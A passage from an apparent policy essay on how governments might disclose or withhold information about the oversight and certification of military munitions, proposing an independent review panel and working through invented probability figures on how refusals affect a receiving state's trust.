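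The account would itself also be dangerous, because it would list the secrets and the clues to them. Only a small office should hold the complete version. When an agency asked about a draft, that office could give a short answer, such as "give the number as a range", without revealing which secret the range protects.

### Leaks and cover-ups

A release check may let the state publish a combination of facts that helps an enemy defeat the munition, and soldiers may die. Or it may lead the state to withhold evidence that the munition's review failed, in which case troops may receive a weapon that attacks tractors, and the receiving state may trust a worthless certificate. Officials have much more reason to worry about the leak, because investigators can find out who approved the release of a fact that an enemy exploits, while nobody is likely to lose a job for withholding a harmless paragraph.

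American rules try to correct this bias. The executive order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal "violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to prevent embarrassment. It also tells them not to classify information when there is significant doubt about the need, although a requester can't enforce that rule in court. President George W. Bush removed an earlier version of the doubt rule in 2003, so governments disagree about whether it is worse to classify too much or too little.

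A ministry can usually disclose a failure of oversight without revealing a weakness in the weapon. It could disclose that an official approved the munition before the trials had finished, but keep the later trial results secret. If it claimed that even the early approval would complete a mosaic, it should have to show an independent reviewer which public items an enemy would combine with that fact, which secret the enemy would infer, and whether the separate team had managed to infer it. This partly answers Pozen's objection, because it makes the ministry's claim testable.

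The team's failure does not prove that a release is safe, because an enemy may have a stolen document that the team lacks. For the few secrets whose loss could decide a battle, the reviewer might reasonably accept a chain with one missing link as grounds for withholding. But the ministry should have to identify the missing link and explain why an enemy might have it. Otherwise, it could use the possibility of an unknown spy to justify withholding everything.

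The ministry that wrote the draft should not decide disputed cases. In the United States, officials with access to classified information can appeal its classification to an interagency panel, whose members represent the State, Defense and Justice departments, the intelligence services, the National Archives and the national security adviser. They know the subject, but all work for the executive branch, which may have an interest in hiding a failure. Judges are more independent. They can examine secret documents in private, and one court appointed a special master to sort through a large number of them. But American judges usually defer to the agency, and a case can take years.

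A better arrangement for a certificate would be a small standing panel, chaired by a judge, with an auditor and a security-cleared AI specialist who does not work for the ministry. It would decide within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and would favour release if the separate team could not infer the secret. The head of government could overrule the panel, but would have to give written reasons to senior legislators from both the governing party and the opposition. They could then judge whether the decision protected a military secret or hid an embarrassing report.

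A panel that reviewed refusals to disclose would also make them easier for the receiving state to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that the receiving state is 50 per cent confident that another state's oversight is real. Suppose also that 30 per cent of states with real oversight, and 60 per cent of those with sham oversight, would withhold an audit on the grounds that it could reveal capabilities when combined with other disclosures. A refusal alone would lower the receiving state's confidence to 33 per cent. If the panel would uphold 80 per cent of the refusals by states with real oversight, but only 40 per cent of those by states with sham oversight, an upheld refusal would leave confidence at 50 per cent. This works only if the receiving state believes that the panel is independent. The panel could support that belief by publishing how many refusals it overturned each year,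 as a range if the number was small.
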